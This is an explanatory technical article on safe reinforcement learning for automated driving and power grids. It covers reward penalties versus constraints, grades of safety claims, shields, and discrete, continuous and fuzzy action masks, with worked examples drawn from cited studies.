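# Safe reinforcement learning for automated driving and power grids: fuzzy action masks, constrained planning and safety checks

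## Learned controllers in cars and power grids, and what "safe" can mean

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. It became known through programs that beat human champions at Go and video games. Over the past decade, researchers have also applied it to automated driving, where a learned controller may choose when to change lanes, and to power grids, where it may choose which lines to switch or how much power a battery delivers.

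Mistakes in either setting can injure people or black out a region. Plain RL maximises a sum of rewards without limits on behaviour, and safe RL tries to add those limits. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) quote a 2015 definition of safe RL as learning policies that maximise expected reward while ensuring reasonable performance, respecting safety constraints, or both, during learning, deployment, or both. This definition is so broad that two papers can each report a safe controller but use "safe" in quite different senses.

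### How a controller learns from reward

Researchers usually describe the problem as a Markov decision process. At each time step the controller observes a state, for instance a car's own speed and the relative positions of the six or eight nearest vehicles, or the power flowing on every line of a grid. It takes an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state that depends on the old state, the action and chance. The rule that maps a state to an action, or to a probability for each action, is the policy. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected discounted return,

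G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the r's are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead has a weight of about 0.37. For a car that decides once a second, 100 steps is under two minutes of driving. For a grid controller that acts every five minutes, it is more than eight hours.

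The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onward under a given policy. Its companion Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Once the Q-values for the best possible policy are known, choosing well is easy: take the action with the highest one. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, starts from arbitrary values and corrects one of them after every step:

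Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The term in brackets is the new estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′) minus the old one. The learning rate α sets the fraction of that difference that each update adds to the old estimate. Traffic and power grids have far too many states for a table of values, so a deep Q-network (DQN) approximates the values with a neural network. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy's parameters directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dominant algorithms in driving research are now proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC), which train a policy and a value estimate together.

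None of these algorithms needs equations for how traffic or a grid behaves, which is much of their appeal. But the controller has to explore, finding out what an action does by taking it. One common rule picks a random action with a small probability ε. At ε = 0.05 and one decision a second, a car would make about 180 random choices an hour, and some would steer it into an occupied lane. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes the trade-off between exploring and using what the controller already knows as a long-standing obstacle to safety during learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that random exploration on a real grid could cause serious accidents, so power researchers generally train controllers in simulators.

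### Where RL sits in a car

Driving software usually comes in layers. Perception turns camera, radar and laser data into lanes and objects. Behaviour planning chooses a manoeuvre, such as keeping lane or changing left. Motion planning computes the path and speed profile that carry out the manoeuvre, and tracking control converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands many times a second. (Some authors, Li and colleagues among them, use "motion planning" for everything from the choice of manoeuvre downward.)

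"Highly automated" has no single meaning. On the 0-to-5 scale set by the engineering body SAE International, "high driving automation" is level 4, where the system does all the driving within a defined domain, such as certain motorways, and can bring the car to a safe stop without human help. In German usage, "highly automated" has been used for level 3, where the person may look away but must take over on request. At either level, there is no attentive driver ready to undo a bad lane change within a second.

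RL could replace any of these layers or the whole stack. Many studies of lane changing and overtaking use it at the manoeuvre level, where a DQN or one of its variants chooses between changing left, changing right and keeping lane, and conventional controllers carry out the choice. A lane change takes seconds, so a policy that picks manoeuvres has far fewer decisions to get right than one that sets the steering angle ten times a second. Named actions are also easy to interpret and to connect to the planner below. Direct steering gives finer control, but Li and colleagues warn that it makes learning more sensitive to noise and reward design, and that small observation errors can then cause large swings of the wheel. A set of only three or five actions also helps with safety because software can test each one in turn, which makes it practical to use an action mask, a filter that removes actions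 before the policy chooses.

A menu of manoeuvres may not contain the best response to fast-changing traffic, and switching abruptly between manoeuvres makes driving jerky. Some designs therefore let the policy pick from a set of candidate trajectories, and others output steering and acceleration directly. CarPlanner was the first RL-based planner to outperform the best imitation-based and rule-based planners on nuPlan, a large benchmark built from real driving data. Manoeuvre-level RL is no longer obviously the most capable design.

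Few of these policies have run outside a simulator. Li and colleagues cite lane-change policies that ran on real vehicles, but regard unsafe behaviour as the main obstacle to using RL in real automated driving. *Reinforcement Learning for Lane-Changing Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another survey, finds that no single family of RL algorithms suits all driving scenarios and calls for designs that combine RL with separate safety layers.

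### What a grid controller must respect

A transmission grid carries power at 100,000 to 765,000 volts from generators to substations near consumers. Its operators must keep every line within its thermal limit, hold voltage in a safe range and balance generation with consumption. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, give these as the three constraints that operators may never neglect, and each is expressed numerically.

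Line loading is the current on a line divided by its limit. Above 1, the line heats up and may sag dangerously close to the ground, and if the overload lasts too long, protective equipment disconnects it. Operators cannot choose the route power takes, so when a line drops out, its flow spreads over the remaining lines and may overload them in turn, turning a single failure into a cascade. Voltage limits are usually stated per unit, as a fraction of the nominal value. *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025) gives typical ranges of 0.95 to 1.05 per unit for voltage and 59.8 to 60.2 hertz for frequency on a 60-hertz system. Frequency depends on the balance of the whole system, falling when consumption exceeds generation and rising when generation exceeds consumption.

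Grid operators also plan for failures. N-1 security requires a grid to stay within its limits after losing any single component. Suppose two identical parallel lines each have a limit of 1,000 amperes and carry 600, a loading of 0.6. If one line fails, the other must carry 1,200 amperes, a loading of 1.2. The grid is therefore not N-1 secure, even though both lines are within their limits before the failure.

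Researchers have applied RL to several grid tasks, which run on very different timescales. The table draws on work by Jin, Su and colleagues, and van der Sar and colleagues.

| Task | What the controller sets | Main limits | Typical pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology switching | Which lines are in service; how elements connect inside a substation | Line loading; no consumer or generator cut off | Five-minute steps in the standard simulator |
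| Voltage control | Output of inverters and batteries, transformer settings | Voltage range, device limits | Minutes to hours |
| Frequency control | Power of generators, renewables and flexible loads | Frequency, its rate of change, its lowest point | Real time |
| Dispatch | Output of generators and storage, at least cost | Generator capacity, line flows, voltage | Minutes to hours |
| Restoration after an outage | Which loads to reconnect, and when | Power flow, voltage, stability | Minutes to hours |

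Emergency control after a fault is faster than anything in the table and often requires action within tens of milliseconds.

Topology switching has drawn particular interest because it costs almost nothing, whereas paying generators to change their output is expensive. An operator can reroute power by taking a line out of service or returning it, or by splitting a substation so that its elements connect to separate conductors called busbars. Choosing an action is difficult because there are so many combinations, with about 65,000 actions available on one competition grid of 36 substations. RTE, the French transmission operator, launched a series of such competitions, called Learning to Run a Power Network, in 2019. van der Sar and colleagues point out that the competitions' basic rules correspond to an N-0 setting, in which the controller need not prepare for any failure. Later rounds added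 an opponent that attacks lines, but real operators work to the stricter N-1 standard. A good score under the basic rules therefore does not show whether a controller would be acceptable in a control room.

Real deployments have so far been outside the core of the grid. Su and colleagues list building cooling, where live trials at two sites cut energy use by about 9% and 13%, and combustion control in four Chinese coal plants. They consider safe RL unsuitable at present for protective relays, which must respond within milliseconds, and for core dispatch, where conventional optimisation gives firmer assurance that constraints will hold.

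Much of that conventional assurance comes from model predictive control (MPC), which engineers use in both cars and grids. An MPC controller uses a model to predict the next state from the current state and the control input. At every step it searches for the sequence of inputs that minimises an objective function over a short future while keeping the predicted states and inputs within stated limits. It applies only the first input, measures the new state and solves the problem again. A car with a three-second horizon might plan steering and braking for thirty steps of a tenth of a second each, then carry out only the first. Robust versions bound how far the true state can stray from the predicted one and tighten the limits by that margin. They also require each plan to end in a set of states from which a simple known controller can carry on safely. Under those conditions the limits hold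 for every disturbance within the assumed bound. Brunke and colleagues note that preparing for the worst case usually means poor performance. The controller must also solve an optimisation problem at every step, whereas a trained policy needs only a quick pass through a neural network.

### Why a penalty does not enforce a limit

The obvious way to bring limits into RL is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something bad happens. Suppose a lane change gains a car 1 unit of reward in time saved and carries a 1% risk of a collision, for which the designer has set a penalty of 50. Staying in lane gains nothing. The expected reward of changing lane is

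1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.5

so the policy with the highest expected reward changes lane, and does so at every such opportunity. Over 100 opportunities the expected gain is 100 and the expected penalty 50, while the chance of at least one collision (treating the risks as independent) is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The training has not failed here. This is the best policy for the reward as written.

More generally, such a policy accepts a collision risk p for a gain g whenever p is smaller than g divided by the penalty. For a gain of 1, a penalty of 50 puts the threshold at 2% and a penalty of 1,000 puts it at 0.1%. No finite penalty puts it at zero. If a collision also ends the episode, the policy loses all later reward, which lowers the threshold further but still not to zero.

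Su and colleagues note that if the penalty weight is low, the policy may ignore the constraint, and if it is high, the policy may become overly cautious and stop exploring. With a weight in between, the policy may stay near the boundary and occasionally cross it. In driving, Li and colleagues give the example of a policy that follows slow vehicles indefinitely because the safety and shaping terms in its reward together favor doing so. Rare events are also hard to learn from. If the risk of collision is 0.1% per trial, most batches of 300 trials contain no collision, so the learner has nothing to correct.

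Penalties are still useful. Some driving policies have trained well at large scale on a simple reward for completing the route, with infractions ending the episode or scaling the reward down. Such a reward can produce a policy that drives well on average, but it cannot by itself support a claim that the collision rate stays below a given figure. That claim requires a limit separate from the reward, as in a constrained Markov decision process, which caps expected cost.

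### Three grades of safety claim

Brunke and colleagues rank safety claims by strength, in a scheme that applies equally to cars and grids. The designer writes the constraint as a function c of the state, the control input and any disturbance, where c ≤ 0 means the constraint is satisfied. The levels differ in what the designer promises about c.

A **hard claim** means that c ≤ 0 at every step, for every disturbance the assumptions allow. For example, a driving controller might permit a lane change only if the car could still stop behind the vehicle ahead in the new lane, assuming that vehicle never brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared. Li and colleagues describe related systems that compute a set of safe actions from predictions of the surrounding traffic and replace any action outside that set. Su and colleagues cite a voltage controller for power distribution networks that moves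 every action into the physically permitted range, with a guaranteed safety rate of 100%.

Such a guarantee depends on its assumptions, which can be wrong. A vehicle ahead that hits a stationary lorry decelerates much harder than the assumed limit of 8 metres per second squared, and a distribution company may have the wrong electrical parameters for its own cables. Su and colleagues accept that constraints satisfied in theory may fail in deployment when the simulation model differs from the real system.

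A **probabilistic claim** is that c ≤ 0 holds with probability at least p. In driving, one method keeps the car inside a safe set of states with a chosen probability when it is uncertain how other vehicles will move. In grids, Jin describes voltage and line limits that must hold with a specified probability as the output of solar panels and other small sources varies.

The period p covers matters as much as its size. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020) points out that a high probability of safety at each time step does not guarantee safety over a whole operation. If p is 99.9% per step and failures are independent, a car that checks its constraint ten times a second has about a 45% chance of at least one failure in a minute, which contains 600 checks. Under the same assumptions, a grid controller acting every five minutes has a 25% chance of at least one failure a day. To guarantee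 99.9% for the full minute of driving without assuming independence, the designer would have to keep the failure probability at each step below about two in a million.

An **expected claim** bounds only an average, keeping the expected sum of costs over an episode within a limit d. If each collision costs 1 and d is 0.01 per trip, a car that crashes on one trip in a hundred meets the limit. An expected limit can even allow the gamble described above. If the limit is 0.001 expected collisions per decision, a policy can still make the lane change with a 1% collision risk one time in ten.

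An average cost can also hide how large a violation was. For one voltage controller in the review by Su and colleagues, cost is the amount by which each point of the network strays outside the range of 0.95 to 1.05 per unit. Ignoring discounting, one step at 1.07 adds the same cost (0.02) as twenty steps at 1.051, although the larger excursion is more likely to damage equipment or make it disconnect.

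Much current work on driving is at this grade. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) gave policies a learned model of future constraint violations and tested them on nuPlan and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, another large collection of real traffic. Success rates rose and costs fell, with large effect sizes (0.65 to 0.86 for success, 0.70 to 0.83 for cost), though the benefit depended on the learning algorithm and the dataset. These results show a lower average cost but don't bound the cost of any particular drive.

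A constraint on the expected cost can also bound the chance of exceeding a limit, but it has to be stricter than the limit itself. Jin notes that if the cost is never negative, holding its expected value to 1/κ of the limit ensures that the chance of exceeding the limit is at most 1/κ. To get that chance down to one in a thousand this way, the designer must hold the average to a thousandth of the limit, which will often leave the controller little freedom to act.

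The grade should therefore depend on the consequences of a violation. Jin recommends hard constraints for grid frequency and for each action during critical restoration, and accepts constraints that hold only in expectation for slower quantities such as thermal loading, battery wear and carbon emissions. Su and colleagues observe that most grid constraints must hold at every instant, but some studies turn them into sums over time because sums are easier to train with. In a paper, "satisfying the voltage constraint" may therefore mean that the constraint held at every instant or only that the sum stayed within its limit.

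### Safe while learning, or safe in use

Each of these claims can apply to the finished policy, the training process, or both. A policy can crash thousands of times in a simulator without harming anyone, and may still end up driving well. With many methods for meeting a constraint, early versions of the policy may violate the constraint, and training only gradually brings the policy to satisfy it.

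Simulators differ from the real world. Yu and colleagues argue that a controller trained entirely in simulation is not guaranteed to work on a real grid, and that closing the gap requires training safely on the real system. Any safety claim must then also cover the controller's exploration during training. Learning from recorded data avoids dangerous trials because the controller tries nothing new while it learns, but the records may contain little about the situations the new policy leads to.

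A shield is any component that checks actions while the policy runs and blocks or changes the unsafe ones. It can be used during both training and deployment, but researchers seem too relaxed about removing it after training. Yu and colleagues distinguish two designs. If the learner receives no signal when the shield intervenes, it never learns to avoid unsafe actions, and the shield must stay. If each intervention brings a penalty, they write, a well-trained controller no longer needs the shield. But once the shield is removed, the policy avoids an unsafe action only where the learned penalty outweighs the gain, and only in situations that resemble its training. A hard safety claim made for the shielded controller therefore does not apply to the policy alone. For real grids, Su and colleagues advise backing up even the stronger methods with external safety checks, fallback controllers or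 conservative operating margins.

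## How an action mask changes what a policy learns and does

An action mask removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses, so the policy never proposes one. Most other shields check for forbidden actions after the policy has chosen. The software computes a new mask at every decision.

### From scores to permitted actions

A policy network with discrete actions outputs one score per action. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose a car's network gives a score of 2 to changing left, 1 to keeping lane and 0 to changing right. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

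Suppose a lorry occupies the left lane and the mask forbids changing left. Before the softmax, the software sets the score for changing left to minus infinity (in practice, a huge negative number). Its exponential becomes zero, the total falls to 3.72, and the probabilities become 0, 0.73 and 0.27. Keeping lane is still about 2.7 times as likely as changing right.

However, the chance of changing right has tripled, even though nothing about the right lane has changed. A rule that checks only the left lane therefore makes an unchecked move to the right more likely. The mask must also leave at least one action available, because the softmax divides zero by zero if every score is minus infinity. Designers usually reserve a fallback for this case, such as staying in lane and following the vehicle ahead.

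In Q-learning the mask applies in three places, as Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out for the DQN algorithm. Random exploration picks only among allowed actions, the greedy choice takes the highest Q-value among allowed actions, and so does the learning target:

r + γ max Q(s′,a′), with the maximum over actions a′ allowed in s′

Leaving the mask out of the target causes an error that is easy to miss. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the Q-values in the next state are 10, 4 and 3, with the first action forbidden. The unmasked target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and the masked target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Because the car never takes the forbidden action in that state, no experience directly corrects the Q-value of 10, and the car would learn to seek out states whose value comes from manoeuvres it is forbidden to make.

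### What the policy learns, and what it never learns

Policy-gradient methods raise the scores of actions that led to high returns. If the car in the example keeps its lane and earns a return of 1, the gradient on the three scores is −0.67, 0.76 and −0.09 without a mask. With the mask, it is 0, 0.27 and −0.27, so the experience has no direct effect on the forbidden action's score.

Game-playing programs used this trick for some years before Huang and Ontañón (2020) proved that it was sound, in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*. In any state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy is also differentiable and the usual policy gradient theorem applies to it. The theorem guarantees that the update is correct for the masked policy, but not that the permitted actions are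 safe.

Huang and Ontañón also measured the benefit by training PPO to harvest resources in a small strategy game, on maps from 4×4 to 24×24 squares. A randomly chosen square held a unit the program could command 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and 0.3% on the largest. With masks, PPO reached the full return of 40 on every map. With penalties for invalid choices, it reached 40 only on the smallest map, and only when the penalty was the right size; on the larger maps it averaged 1 or less. They also tried a faulty version of masking that samples from the masked probabilities but computes the gradient from the unmasked ones. It still learned, but the policy changed abruptly from one update to the next, and on the largest map it needed 49% of the training budget to solve the task, against 18% for correct masking.

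*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why penalties do so badly. When the learner tries an action where it is useless, such as descending a staircase where there is none, training lowers that action's probability. Because the network uses the same parameters for all states, the probability also falls in places the learner has not yet reached, including the staircase. Under the paper's assumptions, it falls exponentially with the accumulated updates. Taking a motorway exit is a similar action because it is useless almost everywhere except at the one place where it is essential. In Craftax, a dungeon game with 43 actions, the probability of descending at a staircase dropped from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. The damage was largely temporary, though. With the strongest network,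 unmasked training ended at a return of 43.9, compared with 45.6 for masked training.

A policy trained with a mask can perform much worse without it, so whoever trains with a mask should plan to keep it. With the mask removed, Huang and Ontañón's programs kept some of their skill, scoring 33.5 out of 40 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest, but in Craftax the return fell from 45.6 to −0.9. This can happen because masked actions get zero gradient. Training never lowers an action's score in the states where the mask forbids it, so a policy that has always had a mask may give a high score to steering into the lorry.

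### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues classify methods that give hard safety guarantees in both training and use by how they handle unsafe actions. All these methods need a safety function that labels each state-action pair as verified safe or not. This function may reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

Masking restricts the actions a policy can choose from. Action replacement lets the policy choose freely, then replaces an unsafe choice with a safe action, which is either random or the output of a failsafe controller. Action projection solves an optimisation problem to find the safe action closest to the one the policy chose. It suits continuous quantities such as acceleration better than discrete actions, since there is no obvious distance between changing left and keeping lane.

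These differences affect how likely the car is to carry out each manoeuvre. The probabilities below are for the lane-change example when changing left is unsafe.

| Method | Change left | Keep lane | Change right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Masking | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Replacement by keeping lane | 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Replacement by a random safe action | 0 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

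Only masking preserves the policy's ranking of the two safe manoeuvres. It takes more computation than replacement with a failsafe controller, because the software must check every action at every step instead of only the proposed one. Krasowski and colleagues found that small rounding errors sometimes left the optimisation used in projection without a solution, so projection needs a backup too.

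They compared the methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms (counting PPO's discrete and continuous versions separately), with ten random seeds for each. No protected controller broke a safety limit, while the unprotected ones kept breaking them even after training converged. Replacement earned the highest reward on average in the drone task, the harder of the two.

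That ranking is weak evidence about lane changes because most of the algorithms had continuous actions. For those, the benchmark used a basic mask that handles only box-shaped safe sets centred on the full action range. Krasowski and colleagues also report that discrete masking is easy to implement and performs well. Two driving studies in their survey compared masking with projection, with conflicting results. The masked agent learned slightly faster in one study but reached its goals less often in the other, perhaps because it had only three actions to choose from.

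### Credit for an action the car did not take

Replacement and projection complicate how the learner records experience, a problem that discrete masking avoids. Suppose the policy proposes a left lane change, the shield substitutes staying in lane, and the car earns a reward of 1. The obvious ways to record this experience all have drawbacks.

If the learner records the action it proposed, the data pair changing left into an occupied lane with a reward of 1, and the update makes that proposal more likely. This does little harm while the shield is in place, because the shield replaces "change left" with keeping lane. But a learner that gets no signal from its shield comes to depend on it in this way, and without the shield the same policy drives into the lorry.

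Storing the executed action instead accurately records what happened on the road, but PPO is designed for data from the current policy. In the table above, the car keeps its lane 91% of the time, while the policy gives that action a probability of 0.24, so PPO's updates use the wrong probabilities. DQN and soft actor-critic can learn from actions that another policy chose, so this mismatch affects them less.

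A third option is to record the proposed action but subtract a penalty whenever the shield intervenes. In the drone task, this gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection, and it beat the average of the unprotected controllers. Recording the executed action helped projection but hurt replacement, most visibly with PPO. Krasowski and colleagues recommend the penalty where possible, but warn that a learner may find ways to exploit it in other tasks. The shield is still needed because a penalty does not prevent any action.

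With a discrete mask, the action chosen is always the action executed, and there is only one thing to record.

### Masks for steering angles and power settings

Acceleration, steering and battery output vary continuously, so a mask cannot work by removing actions from a finite list. In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) devised three masks for such cases. For example, a car might be able to accelerate anywhere between −4 and 4 metres per second squared, but be allowed only values from −4 to 1 in its current state. The centre of that allowed range is −1.5.

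The ray mask shrinks each proposal towards that centre:

allowed action = c + (d₁/d₂)(a − c)

Here a is the proposal, c is the centre of the allowed set, d₁ is the distance from c to the edge of the allowed set in the direction of a, and d₂ is the distance from c to the edge of the full range in the same direction. A proposal of 2 becomes −1.5 + (2.5/5.5) × 3.5, or about 0.1. A proposal of 0.5, which was already allowed, becomes about −0.6, so gentle acceleration turns into gentle braking. The policy trains with this conversion in place and can learn to allow for it, but the conversion makes raw proposals a poor guide to what the car will do.

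With the generator mask, the policy picks a number z between −1 and 1, and the car applies −1.5 + 2.5z, which ranges from −4 to 1 and so always lies in the allowed range. With several controls, z becomes a list of numbers and the 2.5 becomes a matrix, whose columns define a many-sided shape called a zonotope. The distributional mask is the most similar to discrete masking. It removes the part of the policy's probability curve above 1 and scales up the rest.

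Each mask affects the policy gradient differently. With the ray mask, the gradient has the same form as for the unmasked policy, because the conversion does not depend on the network's parameters. The generator mask needs a new gradient formula unless its matrix is square and invertible. For the distributional mask, the exact gradient includes a term for the share of probability inside the allowed set. Stolz and colleagues could not compute that term's gradient for zonotopes, so they left it out, which biases learning.

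They tested the masks with PPO on four simulated tasks, training ten times with each method. In "Seeker", a point must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Two other tasks involve steadying a drone, and in the fourth a two-legged robot walks under a limit on total power. The table gives average returns after training, where higher is better.

| Method | Seeker | Drone in a plane | Drone in 3D | Walker |
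|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not run |

All three masks beat plain PPO on every task where they were tested. They also clearly beat replacement on Seeker and the walker, and roughly matched it on the drones. Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking outperforms replacement when the allowed set is not too small. The allowed set covered 70% of the action range in Seeker and 25 to 28% for the drones. The walker does not fit this pattern, since only about 8% of its range was allowed, but its allowed set never changes and may be easier to learn. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 993 for the ray mask on the walker.

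Plain PPO failed on the walker because each breach of the power limit ended the episode. With the limit switched off, it did slightly better than PPO with the ray mask, but almost all its actions exceeded the limit. The ray mask therefore reduced performance only slightly on this task. Computing time rose by a factor of 1.6 with the generator mask, 2.7 with the ray mask and about 170 with the distributional mask, which was not tested on the walker for that reason.

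These masks work only if someone can supply the allowed set and the set is convex, meaning that it has no gaps or dents. If a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right but cannot go straight, the safe steering angles form two separate ranges, and the mask would have to allow only one of them, chosen in advance. Stolz and colleagues acknowledge that finding the set can be a major challenge, especially when it defines which actions are safe and changes with every state.

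### A steering mask in CARLA

In driving research, a mask may be meant to speed up training rather than prevent collisions. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, used one for this purpose in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Their policy chose among 22 combinations of eleven steering positions, from −0.5 to 0.5 (full lock is 1), and two throttle settings. The mask allowed only steering positions at most two steps from the current one, which left at most ten combinations and prevented abrupt steering. They trained the policy with MaskablePPO, a version of PPO with built-in masking that grid researchers also use.

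They compared the mask with the full set of actions, with a fixed set of five steering positions, and with relative steering, where the policy chooses how far to turn the wheel from its current position. They tested each design five times on each of eleven routes in one simulated town. Four routes were straight, four had one turn, two had several turns, and one was the full training route. The table shows the share of drives that reached the goal and the number of training steps each design needed to reach 60% of the best average reward any design achieved. The overall figure weights each route equally.

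| Design | Straight | One turn | Several turns | Training route | Overall | Steps (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 50% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 64% | 1.88 |
| Steering mask | 100% | 25% | 50% | 100% | 64% | 2.75 |
| Five fixed positions | 75% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 64% | 1.41 |
| Relative steering | 100% | 70% | 50% | 80% | 78% | 1.02 |

Training with the mask took 46% more steps to reach the target than training with the full set of actions, making it the slowest design, and the overall success rate was the same. The near-doubling of training speed that Delavari and colleagues highlight came from relative steering. The mask did keep the car closer to the middle of its lane on most routes.

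Even the differences in success are less certain than 55 drives per design would suggest. In testing, the policy always took its most probable action, so repeats of a route were probably very similar. A 25% success rate on four one-turn routes would result if the car always completed one route and always failed the other three. If so, the effective sample is closer to eleven routes than to 55 drives.

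This mask would be close to useless as a safety device. It depends only on the current steering position, not on walls, kerbs or other vehicles, so it permits a smooth turn into any of them. It could also block a sharp swerve that would avoid a crash, and the policy had no brake as an alternative. Only the reward discouraged collisions, through a penalty of 50 and the end of the episode.

### The rule behind the mask

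A mask's safety depends on the rule that computes it. In *Elements of Effective Deep Reinforcement Learning towards Tactical Driving Decision Making*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2018) added two hand-written masks to the same kind of trained DQN. Without a mask, the car completed 83% of its test drives. The first mask forbade lane changes while the car moved slowly in its planned lane, which raised completion to 84.5%. The second also forbade entering cycle lanes and oncoming lanes, which raised completion to 90%, though the car drove slightly slower.

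Designers can build masks from several kinds of knowledge. *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* (Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) combines masks based on the vehicle's physical limits, traffic rules and safety. Other researchers compute masks from fuzzy rules, which grade how acceptable an action is, or from every position that surrounding vehicles could reach.

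Krasowski and colleagues say that a hard guarantee requires a model that covers everything the real system might do, and sensors whose errors stay within known bounds. A mask that checks for vehicles in the next lane offers no protection from a motorcycle that the sensors missed. In driving, designers often guarantee only "legal safety", a weaker standard that does not count unavoidable collisions that other road users cause.

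Some recent work tries to learn the mask instead. Zabounidis and colleagues trained their network to predict which actions were valid, so that it could later run without the true mask. In Craftax, the policy scored 43.2 with predicted masks and 48.8 with true masks, a loss of 11%. They report a 2% loss because they compare 43.2 with the 43.9 from unmasked training. The predictions were about 99% accurate. That is enough for a game, but a car that judged three manoeuvres a second at that accuracy would make nearly two mistakes a minute.

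*Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) describes a method in which people write the conditions for each action, for example that a Sudoku digit must not already appear in the same row. A neural network learns only to translate the raw input, such as an image of the board, into facts that those conditions can refer to. A logical structure gives zero probability to impossible combinations of facts, and the software masks every action whose conditions fail under the most probable combination.

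With Han and colleagues' method, between 0.1% and 6.1% of training episodes on Sudoku, graph colouring and placing queens on a chessboard included a violation, whereas plain PPO broke the rules in nearly every episode of most tasks. They have not tested the method on driving or power grids. The method learns from examples of broken rules, and violations were most frequent early in training, before the network could reliably recognise what was on the board. On a road, some of those early examples would be collisions, so a mask of this kind would have to start training in a simulator.

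## Fuzzy action masks: how they are built and where they have been used

An ordinary action mask gives every action a 1 or a 0. That suits a rule such as "never steer into an occupied lane", but many traffic rules use vague words. German road traffic regulations, for instance, let a driver pass on the right if the queue in the left lane is moving "slowly", and then only at a "slightly higher" speed. A fuzzy action mask turns each of these words into a number between 0 and 1, then combines the numbers to compute how far the situation permits each action.

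### Membership functions and rule strength

An ordinary set either contains a thing or does not. A fuzzy set, which the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, contains things by degree, and a membership function μ gives the degree. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *KoGuN*, offer the example of a learner driver whose car has drifted a distance x to the right of the middle of the road. The degree to which the drift is "large" is

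μ(x) = 0.5x − 1, kept between 0 and 1

so a drift of 2 has degree 0, a drift of 3 has degree 0.5, and any drift of 4 or more has degree 1. For a home battery, Cavus, Dissanayake and Bell (2025), in *Deep-Fuzzy Logic Control for Optimal Energy Management*, treat the charge as fully "low" up to 33% and not at all low from 70%, with a straight line in between. A charge of 50% is therefore low to degree (70 − 50)/37, or 0.54.

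These degrees measure how well a word fits a value, and they are not probabilities. The controller may know for certain that the battery is at 50%, and the word "low" still fits that charge to a degree of 0.54.

Fuzzy rules have the form "IF the gap is short AND the follower is closing fast, THEN changing left is unacceptable". In the most common version, AND takes the smaller of two degrees, OR takes the larger, and NOT subtracts a degree from 1. A rule's strength is the degree to which its whole IF part is true.

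The numbers in the following example are illustrative and do not come from any published system. A car is about to change left, and the next vehicle in the left lane is 20 metres behind and closing at 6 metres per second. The designer has defined a gap as fully short at 10 metres and not at all short at 35, and a closing speed as not at all fast at 2 metres per second and fully fast at 8. With straight lines between those points, the degrees are

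gap short: (35 − 20)/25 = 0.6

follower closing fast: (6 − 2)/6 = 0.67

The rule fires with strength 0.6, the smaller of the two values, so the permission for changing left is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If several rules restrict the same action, OR takes the largest of their firing strengths.

Some fuzzy systems compute AND by multiplying the degrees instead of taking the smaller one. The rule would then fire at 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.4, and the permission would be 0.6. A designer who forbids everything below 0.5 would therefore allow the manoeuvre, whereas taking the smaller degree would forbid it in the same traffic situation.

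### With a threshold, the mask is an ordinary boundary

The simplest way to use a permission is to compare it with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and a lane change has a permission of 0.4, the software forbids the lane change by setting its score to minus infinity, as with any other mask.

Because AND takes the smaller degree, the rule's strength exceeds 0.5 exactly when both degrees do. "Short" exceeds 0.5 when the gap is under 22.5 metres, and "fast" does when the follower is closing at more than 5 metres per second, so the fuzzy mask behaves exactly like a plain rule that forbids changing left when both conditions hold. Only the points where the membership functions cross 0.5 affect the mask, so their slopes make no difference. Adding more conditions and rules in the same way adds more such limits.

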